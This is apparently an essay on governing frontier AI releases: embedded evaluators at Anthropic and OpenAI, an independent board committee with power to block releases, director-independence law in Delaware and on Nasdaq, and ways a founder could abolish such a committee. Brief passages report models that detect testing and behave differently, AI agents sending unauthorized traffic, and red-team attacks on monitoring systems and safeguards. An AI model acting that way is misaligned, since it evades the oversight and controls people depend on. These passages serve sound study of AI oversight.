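Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly through external connections, without seeing how the developer used the models internally. In 2026, a few evaluators began working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an embedded assessment.

The first outside reviews were small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

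In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI towards keeping that promise. On October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with such access. The team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

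This power soon mattered for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, but that METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers must still take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

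OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

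Critics said the program fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access. She said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

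Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's six-week pilot, which was to begin in early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee.

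Redactions in evaluators' reports keep information from the public, but not necessarily from directors. Limits on access are more serious for a committee, since evaluators can't report what the company never let them see. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw, but directors should hear about the flaw at once, since they may be about to vote on the model.

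Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They say serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and companies should give a specific reason whenever they deny access. A committee could use those reasons to decide whether it has enough evidence to approve a release.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the executives whose work they check. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. But the industry has no settled way to fund such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If the committee chose the evaluators and paid them from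 its own budget, their next contract would not depend on pleasing management.

These evaluators can give a committee evidence that it could not gather itself. None of them can stop a release, but a committee with approval power could act on their warnings.

### Sharma's three tests

A committee with good evidence and full legal authority may still feel unable to block a deployment. Sharma's three tests for investors cover authority, money and the consequences of bypassing the rules.

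He wants companies to state in advance what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts, and who can pause a release or override a pause. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later.

The money test is the most useful of the three because legal documents barely cover it. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer would estimate how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash, financial forecasts and pay. Sharma calls the 90 days a stress test, not a universal standard. If directors discover during a review that a delay would cause a financial crisis, they will find it very hard to vote for the delay. The risk is greatest at companies with large fixed commitments. The Information estimated that Anthropic's computing agreements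 over the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, and much of that commits the company for years.

Sharma thinks a bypassed safeguard should lead to a prompt report to the board committee, a plan to correct the problem, and clear consequences for whoever was responsible. He also advises business customers to negotiate for notice of major changes to promised protections and, where feasible, a right to leave. Customers could then punish a bypass even if the board didn't, which may matter most when the person responsible is a founder the board can't easily dismiss.

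A company could pass all three tests on paper without ever having stopped anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to show that someone has used the power to stop a system or tested that power under independent observation, or to admit that neither has happened. A committee could rehearse by pausing a minor release for a day and checking that every team complied.

### An invented release, with dates and costs

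Suppose Larkfield AI, an invented company listed on Nasdaq, plans to release a new model on March 1, 2027. It expects the model to bring in $90 million a month. The company needs approval from its committee of five independent directors to release any model that exceeds a set threshold for cyberattack skills.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in power station software. The head of safety notifies the committee. |
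| January 25 | Management delivers the evidence file, including a written objection from two engineers. |
| February 12 | Outside evaluators report that they got past the safeguards in 6 of 40 attempts. |
| February 19 | The committee votes 4-1 to allow a release to 200 vetted customers on March 1 and to delay the general release. To restart, evaluators must succeed no more than once in 100 new attempts. |
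| April 12 | After engineers rebuild the safeguards, evaluators succeed once in 100 attempts. |
| April 14 | The committee approves the general release and records its reasons. |
| April 15 | The general release goes ahead, 45 days late. |

The vetted customers bring in $20 million a month, so Larkfield earns $70 million a month less than planned, or $105 million less over a month and a half. Larkfield also pays $15 million in penalties to customers who were promised the model by the end of March, and $3 million for outside tests and advice. It recovers $15 million by renting out spare computing capacity. The delay therefore costs $108 million. Larkfield also misses its first-quarter revenue forecast by $70 million, which its chief executive has to explain to investors.

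The chief financial officer had already estimated the cost of a 90-day delay with no sales. Larkfield would lose $270 million in revenue and pay the same $15 million in penalties, but recover $60 million from its spare computing capacity. The shortfall of $225 million is 15% of its $1.5 billion in cash. That would hurt, but the directors could vote on the safety evidence without worrying that a delay would bankrupt the company.

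Whether the delay was worth $108 million depends on how much harm it prevented. If a successful attack would cause $5 billion in damage, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of one by a little over 2 percentage points. But Larkfield might have to pay only $500 million of that damage, and if the directors counted only the company's own losses, the delay would have to lower the chance by almost 22 points. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to count the harm to others.

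### Whether part-time directors can keep up

The Larkfield review took more than five weeks from the first warning to the first decision. Part-time directors could not conduct a review that long for every small update.

The usual proposal is to reserve full reviews for releases that meet the risk test and leave the rest to a named executive, who would report them to the committee each month. The committee could also approve some routine changes in advance. For urgent cases, section 141(c) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a committee create subcommittees unless the company's governing documents or the board resolution creating the committee say otherwise. A subcommittee of two members on call could then impose a short pause within a day.

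A committee could schedule some reviews at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. In a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A committee could commission a similar assessment every quarter and use the results to check the decisions it had delegated.

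Reviewing only a few releases would solve much of the workload problem, but it would miss some dangers. Ten small updates could each fall below the review threshold but together make a model much more dangerous. Comparing each update with the last version the committee reviewed, rather than the one just before it, would help catch this. Tests can also understate the danger of a model that detects it is being tested and behaves differently, so its release might never reach the directors.

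Other dangers do not arise from a release. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from its AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to meet. Its charter would also need to require a review after a serious incident, and someone would still have to recognize that the incident was serious.

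The committee's workload may also grow. NPR reported that METR's November assessment prompted concern because it described Anthropic using AI to speed up model development significantly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI company to publish how long it takes to build and to check a system. If building keeps getting faster and checking does not, more models will pass the threshold each year and reach the same few directors. The directors would have to delay releases, hire more staff, or accept less evidence for each decision.

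## What makes a director independent of a founder

An AI committee will fail if its members are unwilling to refuse a founder. Stock exchanges, courts and investors all want independent directors for this reason, but they test independence in different ways.

### Four kinds of independence

A director can be independent of management, of the controlling shareholder or of the share price, and can also have independent sources of information. A director with one of these kinds of independence may lack the others.

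| Independence | What it requires | A director who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| From management | No job at the company and no income that its executives control | A former head of research who left last year and still consults for the company |
| From the controlling shareholder | No important ties to the founder, and no need for the founder's support to stay on the board | A retired judge who has never worked for the company but invests in the founder's other businesses |
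| From the share price | Personal wealth that doesn't depend much on the company's stock | An engineer who has never met the founder but holds $5 million of the company's stock options |
| Of information | A way to learn about a model without relying on executives | A professor with no ties and no shares, who sees only the slides that management prepares |

Independence from the share price matters a lot for AI decisions, although discussions of director independence usually focus on management and the controlling shareholder. Nili (2023) argues that directors increasingly have to prevent misconduct even when it is compatible with shareholder value. A dangerous but profitable release is one such problem, and a director whose savings are in the company's stock is badly placed to judge it.

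Directors also need information to act independently of a founder. In *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, Strampelli wants directors who review deals with a controlling shareholder to have full access to the relevant facts. He also wants companies to disclose more of these directors' views, so that directors who seem biased risk their reputations. An AI committee could have the same access when it reviews releases and could publish more of its members' views, although it would have to withhold details that might help attackers.

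### What the Nasdaq test leaves out

Under Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2), an independent director cannot be an executive or employee of the company, and the board must decide that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The rule also automatically disqualifies anyone who worked for the company in the past three years or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting board fees. A director is also not independent if a close relative was recently an executive officer of the company, or if the director helps run an organization that does a large amount of business with it.

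The automatic exclusions don't cover friendship or joint investments with the founder, or a donation to a university where the director is an ordinary professor. Owning the company's shares doesn't disqualify a director either. The board itself decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence, and at a controlled company the founder chose the board.

Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) reports that the Council of Institutional Investors objected to stock exchanges' independence tests in March 2025. The Council said the tests can miss undisclosed conflicts because they generally rely on questionnaires that directors fill in themselves.

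### How Delaware judges treated friendship and money

Delaware's courts have traditionally looked at each director's circumstances and the decision the director had to make. The best-known example concerns Oracle, the software company founded by Larry Ellison. In January 2001 Ellison sold more than 29 million Oracle shares for over $894 million. On March 1 Oracle announced it would miss its earnings forecast, and the shares fell 21% in a day. Shareholders sued Ellison and three other directors for insider trading.

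Oracle gave a committee of two newer directors, both tenured Stanford professors, full authority to decide whether the company should pursue claims against other directors. The committee interviewed 70 witnesses and produced a 1,110-page report, which concluded that Oracle should drop the claims. Because the accused directors had ties to Stanford, the judge refused to end the case (Strine, 2003, *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*). One was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee's members. Another had personally given the university $4.1 million. The medical foundation of Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, had paid or pledged Stanford nearly $10 million, and he had discussed funding a $170 million scholarship program there.

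None of the accused could have had the professors fired, and Strine didn't think anyone dominated them. But he held that money and fear are not the only sources of bias, writing that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus." Nobody would trust a wealthy man to investigate a lawsuit against his wealthy brother, even if neither needs the other's money. Strine thought the committee, which had the burden of proof, had failed to remove reasonable doubt about the professors' impartiality. He did not find that they were biased, and he thought their ties might have made them either tougher or more lenient.

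The ruling is especially relevant to AI committees because many qualified candidates are academics. A computer scientist may have no contract with an AI company while their colleagues rely on its grants or free computing. Under Strine's approach, a court could consider that dependence even if the scientist received nothing personally.

But Strine also thought it was easier to refuse a friend's proposal than to sue the friend over something already done. A tie that disqualified someone from investigating a founder might therefore matter less on a committee that only approves releases. The Delaware Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell ice cream case. The court doubted that a director who owed his career to the family that ran the company could impartially decide whether to sue its chief executive, even though the director had once voted against the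 chief executive on a governance question. But an AI committee has to keep saying no, perhaps several times a year, to someone its members meet regularly.

In a later case, a shareholder challenged Oracle's purchase of NetSuite, a software company in which Ellison had a large stake. Oracle already had a standing committee to review deals involving Ellison, but the court let the case proceed because of doubts about the board's independence from him (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Delaware Chancery Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Oracle Shareholder Derivative Action*, 2018). After a trial, the court ruled in Ellison's favor in 2023.

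### The 2025 amendments and the first rulings

In March 2025, after reports that large companies were considering moving their legal homes to other states, Delaware made it easier for courts to presume that a director is independent. Under section 144(d)(2) of the Delaware Code, courts presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has decided that the director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who does.

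The exchange test, which Strine had dismissed in a footnote as a set of "blanket labels", thus became the starting point for judges. The amendment does close one gap by requiring the board to treat a controlling shareholder with a stake in the decision as if that shareholder were the company when it applies the exchange's criteria. A director who had recently received $150,000 in consulting fees from the founder personally would therefore not get the presumption.

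The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, rejecting two constitutional challenges, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The first ruling on the presumption came in June, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ayers v. Foley* (2026). A shareholder of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had challenged a $50 million stock award to its founder, William Foley. Three of the directors whose independence the shareholder questioned sat on boards of other companies Foley led and owned small stakes alongside him in a hockey team. Two of them had also invested with him in European soccer clubs.

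The court held that these ties, even taken together, did not overcome the presumption. The shareholder had not shown that the board fees mattered to directors who already had successful careers, or that the joint investments gave Foley any power over them. The judge, Lori Will, wrote that "volume alone cannot substitute for materiality". Horvath, Siegel and Wang (2026), in *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, expect the presumption to apply to other kinds of shareholder lawsuit. The ruling doesn't prove that Strine's case would come out differently today, because the burden of proof in *Ayers* fell on the shareholder, not on the directors.

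A second ruling, *Dodiya v. Franklin*, followed in August, over the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a firm controlled by the chief executive's father. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) reports that the presumption protected a director who had earned more than $12 million as an executive working with Whole Earth's executive chairman, because that job had ended in 2014. It also protected a director whom the buyer had once appointed to another company's board.

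The board still lost the amendments' protection at this early stage because of how it had allegedly handled information. The chief executive had leaked confidential documents to his father's firm and refused to promise to stop, yet the board later gave him access to material about the sale. The committee reviewing the sale kept minutes for only two of its twenty meetings, according to the opinion in LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026). Even so, the court dismissed the claims against the five outside directors. Legally independent directors can therefore avoid personal liability even when they are accused of carelessness.

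These rules would rarely apply to an AI release. A founder usually profits from a release the same way other shareholders do, and the statute's definition of a material interest excludes benefits that shareholders generally receive. A Delaware court might see a conflict if the release gave the founder's other company exclusive use of the model, but not if the founder just wanted to release it sooner. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so section 144 doesn't apply to it. Section 21.4161 of the Texas code lets a listed company ask a court to rule in advance on whether a committee's members are independent, but only for committees that review deals with insiders.

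A company that wants an independent AI committee should write its own test of independence into the committee charter. The test could cover joint investments and close friendships with the founder, as well as research funding from the founder or the company. Someone the founder didn't choose, such as an outside lawyer hired by the committee, could check the directors' answers every year.

### Who appoints and replaces the directors

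Even a strict test of a director's past does little to predict what will happen after the director refuses a release. Suppose a founder with 80% of the votes picks a stranger who owns no shares. The director votes against a release in March, and in May the founder leaves the director off the list of candidates for the annual election, without having to give a reason. The remaining committee members notice and find it harder to refuse the next release.

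Delaware law gives this incentive little weight. Under Section 144(d)(3), nomination or election by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence of bias. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) lists this provision among the benefits for directors. The rule is understandable, because without it hardly anyone at a controlled company could count as disinterested. But a director can pass the legal test while depending entirely on the founder for the seat.

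Under section 141(k), a founder who holds a majority of the votes can usually remove a Delaware director at any time, with or without cause. If the company elects only some of its directors each year, shareholders generally need cause to remove one. Directors elected by a particular class of shares have stronger protection, because only that class can remove them without cause.

Directors whom a founder can replace sometimes resist the founder anyway. Some have enough money and standing not to need the seat, and a founder who dropped a director just after a safety dispute would attract unwelcome attention. But a company can't count on finding such directors, and it's hard to tell in advance who they are.

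A single long, nonrenewable term would remove a director's fear of losing the next election, but not the hope of a reward from the founder. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin, 2019) argues that the usual focus on directors' past ties and fear of retaliation is too narrow, because controlling shareholders can also influence directors by offering future benefits. A founder with several companies can offer many board seats and consulting jobs. A charter could bar committee members from accepting any of them for, say, three years after they leave.

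Changing who appoints directors may work better than either restriction, and Anthropic's trust is one attempt at this. At OpenAI, by contrast, overlapping boards make it harder to tell whom the directors answer to.

### Letting public investors choose some directors

Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, and Hamdani, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed a more general solution in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017). They argue that directors who depend on the controller for election and renewal have an incentive to go along with the controller's wishes, or at least too little incentive to protect public investors. They would let public investors decide, or strongly influence, who fills some of the board's seats, and they call these directors "enhanced-independence" directors.

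The proposal allows public investors different degrees of power. They could elect these directors outright or veto the founder's candidates. Or they might vote only when a director's term comes up for renewal, so that a founder could choose a new director but could not punish one who had protected investors. At a company like SpaceX, where Musk would win any ordinary election, a separate vote would let a majority of the other shareholders block his candidate.

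Delaware law already allows a company's certificate of incorporation to let the class of shares sold to the public elect the members of the AI committee. Under section 141(k), the founder's class could not then remove those members without cause. Some other countries also give outside shareholders a say in choosing directors. Italian listed companies reserve at least one board seat for minority shareholders' candidates, and in 2014 the UK introduced a separate vote of independent shareholders on the independent directors of some controlled companies.

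The proposal fits business deals better than AI releases. Bebchuk and Hamdani want these directors to vet decisions where the controller's interests differ substantially from those of public investors, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), who build on the idea, also focus on such conflicts. But public investors and the founder may both profit from a risky release while other people bear the harm. Letting investors choose the AI committee would make it more independent of the founder without necessarily making it care more about public safety.

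It is also unclear who would choose the directors. Strampelli raises this problem in discussing the growth of passive investing, and sees a driving role for activist hedge funds, which buy stakes to change how companies behave. Index funds own thousands of companies and have little reason to study candidates for an AI committee at one of them. A hedge fund would study the candidates, but it might nominate someone who wanted faster releases.

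Defenders of founder control also object more broadly that investors knew the terms when they bought the shares. *Control and Its Discontents* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2024) criticizes Delaware courts for scrutinizing controlling shareholders too strictly in matters other than freeze-outs, in which a controller buys out everyone else, and similar deals. The paper is about court review, but its concern for a controller's right to vote its own shares also applies to board elections. Founders who dislike a new rule can also move their company's legal home to another state. Fidelity National Financial moved from Delaware to Nevada the day after the *Ayers* lawsuit began.

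A voluntary arrangement would avoid much of this objection, but the founder has to agree to it. The best time to ask is before the company goes public, when large investors can still offer a lower price or refuse to buy. After that, a founder with most of the votes has little reason to give any of them up.

### Whether independent directors might be less cautious

All of this assumes that independence makes directors more careful, but it might make them less careful than a founder committed to safety.

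Independent directors of an ordinary corporation mostly serve outside shareholders, since shareholders elect the directors and can sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of other people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so those other people have to rely on the directors' goodwill.

The next premise is that outside shareholders want faster releases than are safe. A delay hurts the company's next quarterly results, while most of the harm from a bad release may fall on strangers, as in the Larkfield example. Diversified investors have some reason to care about that harm, because they also own shares in the banks, insurers and power companies that a cyberattack might damage. However, they don't bear the harm from deaths or damage to public services, and many fund managers are judged on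 short-term returns.

The argument also depends on the founder being willing to give up money for safety. Some founders might be, and a founder with secure voting control can accept a lower share price without fear of dismissal. But voting control protects a reckless founder just as well, and former OpenAI staff criticized the safety record of xAI, which its founder controlled. Even a sincere founder can change their mind under pressure from competitors, or sell the company, so investors would be relying on one person's character for decades.

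Making the committee more independent would not necessarily lead to riskier releases if the committee can only block them. A release would need the agreement of both management and the committee, so a cautious founder could still hold back a model that the directors were happy to approve.

The danger is greater when independent directors have other powers. A majority of the full board can replace a chief executive who keeps delaying products, or tie executives' bonuses to launch dates. A founder might also give up voting control to satisfy investors who want independent directors, and later lose an argument about a release. Even without those powers, the committee could make the founder less careful, since the founder may be tempted to treat the directors' approval as proof that a model is safe.

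The argument is therefore a good reason to limit the committee's power to stopping and delaying releases, and to let management refuse a release without the committee's consent, but it is a weak reason to leave a founder unchecked. It also suggests that the committee should include people who would lose little if the share price fell.

### Expertise and pay in shares

The people best able to judge a safety report often have worked for an AI company, own stock in one, or do research that one pays for. A rule that excluded all of them would leave a committee of retired executives and lawyers, who might be independent of the founder but unable to tell whether a test was any good. They would then rely on management's explanations, so their information would not be independent.

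Nasdaq doesn't count a director as independent if the company employed them in the past three years, which is a poor compromise for AI companies. Someone who left four years ago may still hold a fortune in the company's shares but know little about its current models. People who now work for a competitor have recent knowledge, but they may be biased against a rival's release. Federal antitrust law, under section 8 of the Clayton Act, also generally bars a person from being a director or officer of two large competing companies.

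A committee could instead require a majority of its members to pass the strictest test and let one or two experts with disclosed, limited ties fill the other seats. On a committee of five that needs three votes to approve a release, two such experts could not approve one by themselves. Experts with larger conflicts could advise the committee without voting. The committee would still have access to most of their knowledge, although the voting members might still defer to them.

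Stock pay can compromise the independence of even a carefully chosen committee. Large US companies usually pay directors partly in stock so that they share investors' interests, but this ties the directors' wealth to the release they are judging. Courts seldom treat such holdings as a conflict. In *Ayers*, the court cited an earlier case in which a shareholder alleged that company stock made up much of a director's net worth. The allegation failed because the shareholder had not stated the director's net worth, which outsiders can rarely find out.

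Stock options are worse than shares because a director who holds them gains if the price rises but loses nothing if it falls below where it started. Suppose Larkfield's stock trades at $100 and would stay there if the committee delayed a release. If the release goes ahead, there is an 80% chance that the price rises to $110 and a 20% chance that an accident cuts it to $40. The average price after a release is $96, so a director who owns shares would lose an average of $4 per share and should prefer to wait. A director with options to buy at $100 would gain $10 per share in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one. That is an average gain of $8 per share, which gives the director a reason to approve.

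Replacing options with shares that directors can't sell until several years after they leave would make them consider slower-moving risks to the company, but they still wouldn't bear harm to outsiders. A fixed cash fee is better for an AI committee, as long as losing it wouldn't ruin a member. An outside party should set the fee, or the company should fix it before the members join, because directors who decide their own pay have a conflict of interest. In *Ayers*, the court dismissed the challenge to Foley's award but allowed part of the claims over the directors' own pay to proceed, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery issues first decision interpreting SB 21* (2026).

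## Whether a founder can override or abolish the committee

A founder who can't persuade the committee may try to change the rules it works under. The votes needed to change them depend on which legal document contains the veto.

### Counting the votes

Suppose Norwick AI, another invented company, is a Delaware corporation with seven directors. Four are the founder and three loyal colleagues. The other three are independent and make up the AI committee, which has just blocked a release. The founder's Class B shares carry 50.1% of the votes, and the public's Class A shares carry 49.9%. Both classes vote together to elect the directors each year.

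The table runs roughly from the easiest protection to undo to the hardest.

| Where the veto is written | Lifting the veto or dissolving the committee | Replacing its members | What a separate vote of the public shares changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution or committee charter | 4 of 7 directors | 4 of 7 directors | If the public elects the members, the founder can't remove them from the board, but four directors can still dissolve the committee |
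| Bylaw | 501 votes, or 4 of 7 directors if they may amend the bylaws | 501 votes | If the certificate requires it, repeal also needs 250 public votes |
| Certificate of incorporation | 4 of 7 directors and 501 votes | 501 votes | Repeal also needs 250 public votes, as does replacing members whom the public elects |
| Special share | The same, plus the shareholder's consent | The special shareholder, if that share elects them | Adds a second group whose consent the founder needs |
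| Contract with investors | The investors' consent, or a breach | 501 votes, unless the founder has agreed not to use them | Nothing, unless the contract requires it |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator's consent or a court's | 501 votes, unless the agreement covers membership | Nothing |

A board resolution offers the committee almost no protection against a founder with a board majority. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, directors normally act by a majority of those present, and four of Norwick's seven directors are enough to hold a meeting. The founder's side could rewrite the committee charter at a single meeting. A founder with only two allies on the board could instead use section 228 to replace an independent director. That section lets shareholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, unless the certificate of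 incorporation forbids it.

A bylaw ranks above a board resolution, so directors must follow it until someone amends it. But under section 109 of the Delaware Code, shareholders always keep the power to amend the bylaws, and Norwick's founder has most of the votes. A bylaw that only shareholders could amend would protect the committee better against executives who dominated the board but owned little stock than against such a founder.

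A founder with a majority of the votes can't use a bylaw to take over every company decision. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* describes a 2015 case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove a company's officers, because that choice belonged to the directors. Norwick's founder could probably use a bylaw to dissolve the committee, but the board, or an executive acting with its authority, would still have to approve the release.

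### Making the certificate hard to change

Although the certificate of incorporation ranks above the bylaws, section 242 of the Delaware Code generally lets a company amend it if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes agree. Norwick's founder controls a majority of both the board and the votes, so putting the committee's veto in an ordinary clause of the certificate would delay its removal but not prevent it.

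The certificate becomes an obstacle when it requires votes the founder doesn't have. Section 102(b)(4) allows such a requirement, and section 242(b)(4) prevents a company from repealing it with a smaller vote. If changing the committee required two-thirds of all votes, Norwick's founder would need 667 votes, including 166 from the public, about a third of the public's total. If it also required a separate majority of the public shares, the founder would need at least 250 public votes.

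The separate vote matters most when the founder has a very large majority. *'Tap dancing through a minefield'* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Musk holds roughly 82% of SpaceX's votes. With that share, he could meet a two-thirds requirement alone, but not a requirement for a majority of the other shareholders' votes.

Delaware law automatically gives a class of shares a separate vote only in limited cases, such as when an amendment would harm the class's own powers or special rights. A Delaware court held in a case involving Fox Corporation that protecting officers from some lawsuits did not affect a special right of Fox's nonvoting shares. A clause that only created an AI committee might therefore give Norwick's public shareholders no separate vote on its repeal. The certificate should explicitly require that vote, or make electing the committee's members a right of the public class.

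Even if the committee's powers are protected, Section 141(k) would let Norwick's founder remove all three members with 501 votes, and companies have limited freedom to prevent this. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) describe a 2015 ruling that even a certificate can't restrict removal to misconduct or other cause when all directors face election every year. Davis and Sharifi (2017) explain in *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* that a bylaw can't require an unusually large vote for removal either. Letting the public class elect the members protects them more reliably.

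The certificate can also give directors unequal votes. If each of the three committee members had two votes on AI releases and the other four directors had one each, the committee would win a board vote six to four. Section 141(d) allows this, but it also allows the certificate to give a founder extra votes.

A founder may also be able to bypass a protected veto without repealing it. Suppose Norwick's certificate let two-thirds of the directors override the committee. On a board of seven, that would take five votes, and the founder has only four directors. But if the bylaws set the size of the board, the founder could enlarge it to nine and add two allies, giving the founder's side the six votes it would then need. The certificate should therefore fix the board's size as well.

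A founder could also escape the committee's veto by merging the company or reincorporating it in another state. Sections 251 and 266 of Delaware's corporation law let a company merge or convert with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes, unless the certificate requires more. The new company's documents might not contain the veto. Norwick's protection should cover these transactions and also bind its subsidiaries, so that the founder can't move the model to one that has no committee.

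### Special shares, contracts and regulators

Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a company create a class of shares with its own voting powers, even if the class has only one share. Norwick could give such a share to a nonprofit and require the nonprofit's consent for any change to the committee. An amendment removing this right would harm the share's class, so the nonprofit would have a separate vote on it. Holders of ordinary shares could not override the nonprofit, however many votes they had, unless the certificate allowed an exception.

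According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's trust holds special shares, but a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Such an exception weakens the protection but also lets a company correct a mistake. The holder of a special share might stop paying attention or use its power for some other purpose, and a risk test written in 2026 may make little sense ten years later.

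The founder can't amend a contract by voting. Before listing, Norwick could promise its largest investors that it wouldn't release a high-risk model without the committee's approval. The investors could later waive the promise, or Norwick could break it and pay damages, which might be small if the release cost the investors little money. The contract should therefore say that the investors may ask a court to stop a release.

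A contract with the company limits how the founder votes only if the founder also signs it. *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2024) describes a founder who had a contractual right to block major decisions. After a shareholder sued, the founder agreed to consent to any action that a committee of all eight independent directors decided was in the company's best interests. Norwick's founder could likewise promise not to vote to remove the AI committee's members.

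An agreement with a regulator is usually the hardest protection for a founder to undo, because neither the founder's votes nor the investors' consent can end it. OpenAI has agreements with two states that affect its governance, and a federal order required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee. But regulators can loosen the terms or stop enforcing them. They may also struggle to get such terms from a company that has broken no law and doesn't need their approval.

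### Hollinger and the abolished committee

Delaware judges can sometimes protect a committee even when a founder has enough votes to abolish it. The leading example is the Court of Chancery's decision in *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004). Conrad Black had built a newspaper group that included the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*. Through a holding company, he controlled 72.8% of the votes at the listed company Hollinger International but held a personal economic stake of only around 15%.

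In 2003, after a large shareholder demanded an investigation into more than $70 million in payments to Black and other executives, the board formed a special committee. That November, Black agreed to repay some money, resign as chief executive and lead a search for a deal that would benefit all shareholders equally. Instead he arranged to sell his holding company, and with it control of Hollinger, to the Barclay brothers, who owned newspapers in Britain.

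The directors considered a poison pill, a plan that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by diluting the buyer's stake. Black responded by having his holding company amend Hollinger's bylaws by written consent. The new bylaws abolished a committee the board had set up to respond to the sale. They also required the directors to be unanimous on any significant decision, which gave Black and his allies on the board a veto.

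Leo Strine ruled that the corporation statute allowed these changes. A committee has only the powers that a board resolution or the bylaws give it, and bylaws override resolutions, so shareholders could use a bylaw to abolish a committee that the directors had created.

But Strine struck down the bylaws because Black had adopted them to complete a series of breaches of contract and of his duty of loyalty. He relied on an older Delaware principle that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". He also blocked the sale and upheld the poison pill. The state's supreme court affirmed the decision in April 2005, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005).

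*Hollinger* would help an AI committee most if the founder was trying to conceal wrongdoing or profit at other shareholders' expense. If Norwick's founder wanted to license a model cheaply to another company he owned, and abolished the committee after it objected, a court might see a close parallel to Black's conduct. A founder who sincerely thought the committee was too cautious would have a much better defense. Strine contrasted Black's conduct with an earlier case in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a majority shareholder to impose strict bylaws on a board, because that shareholder had done nothing wrong.

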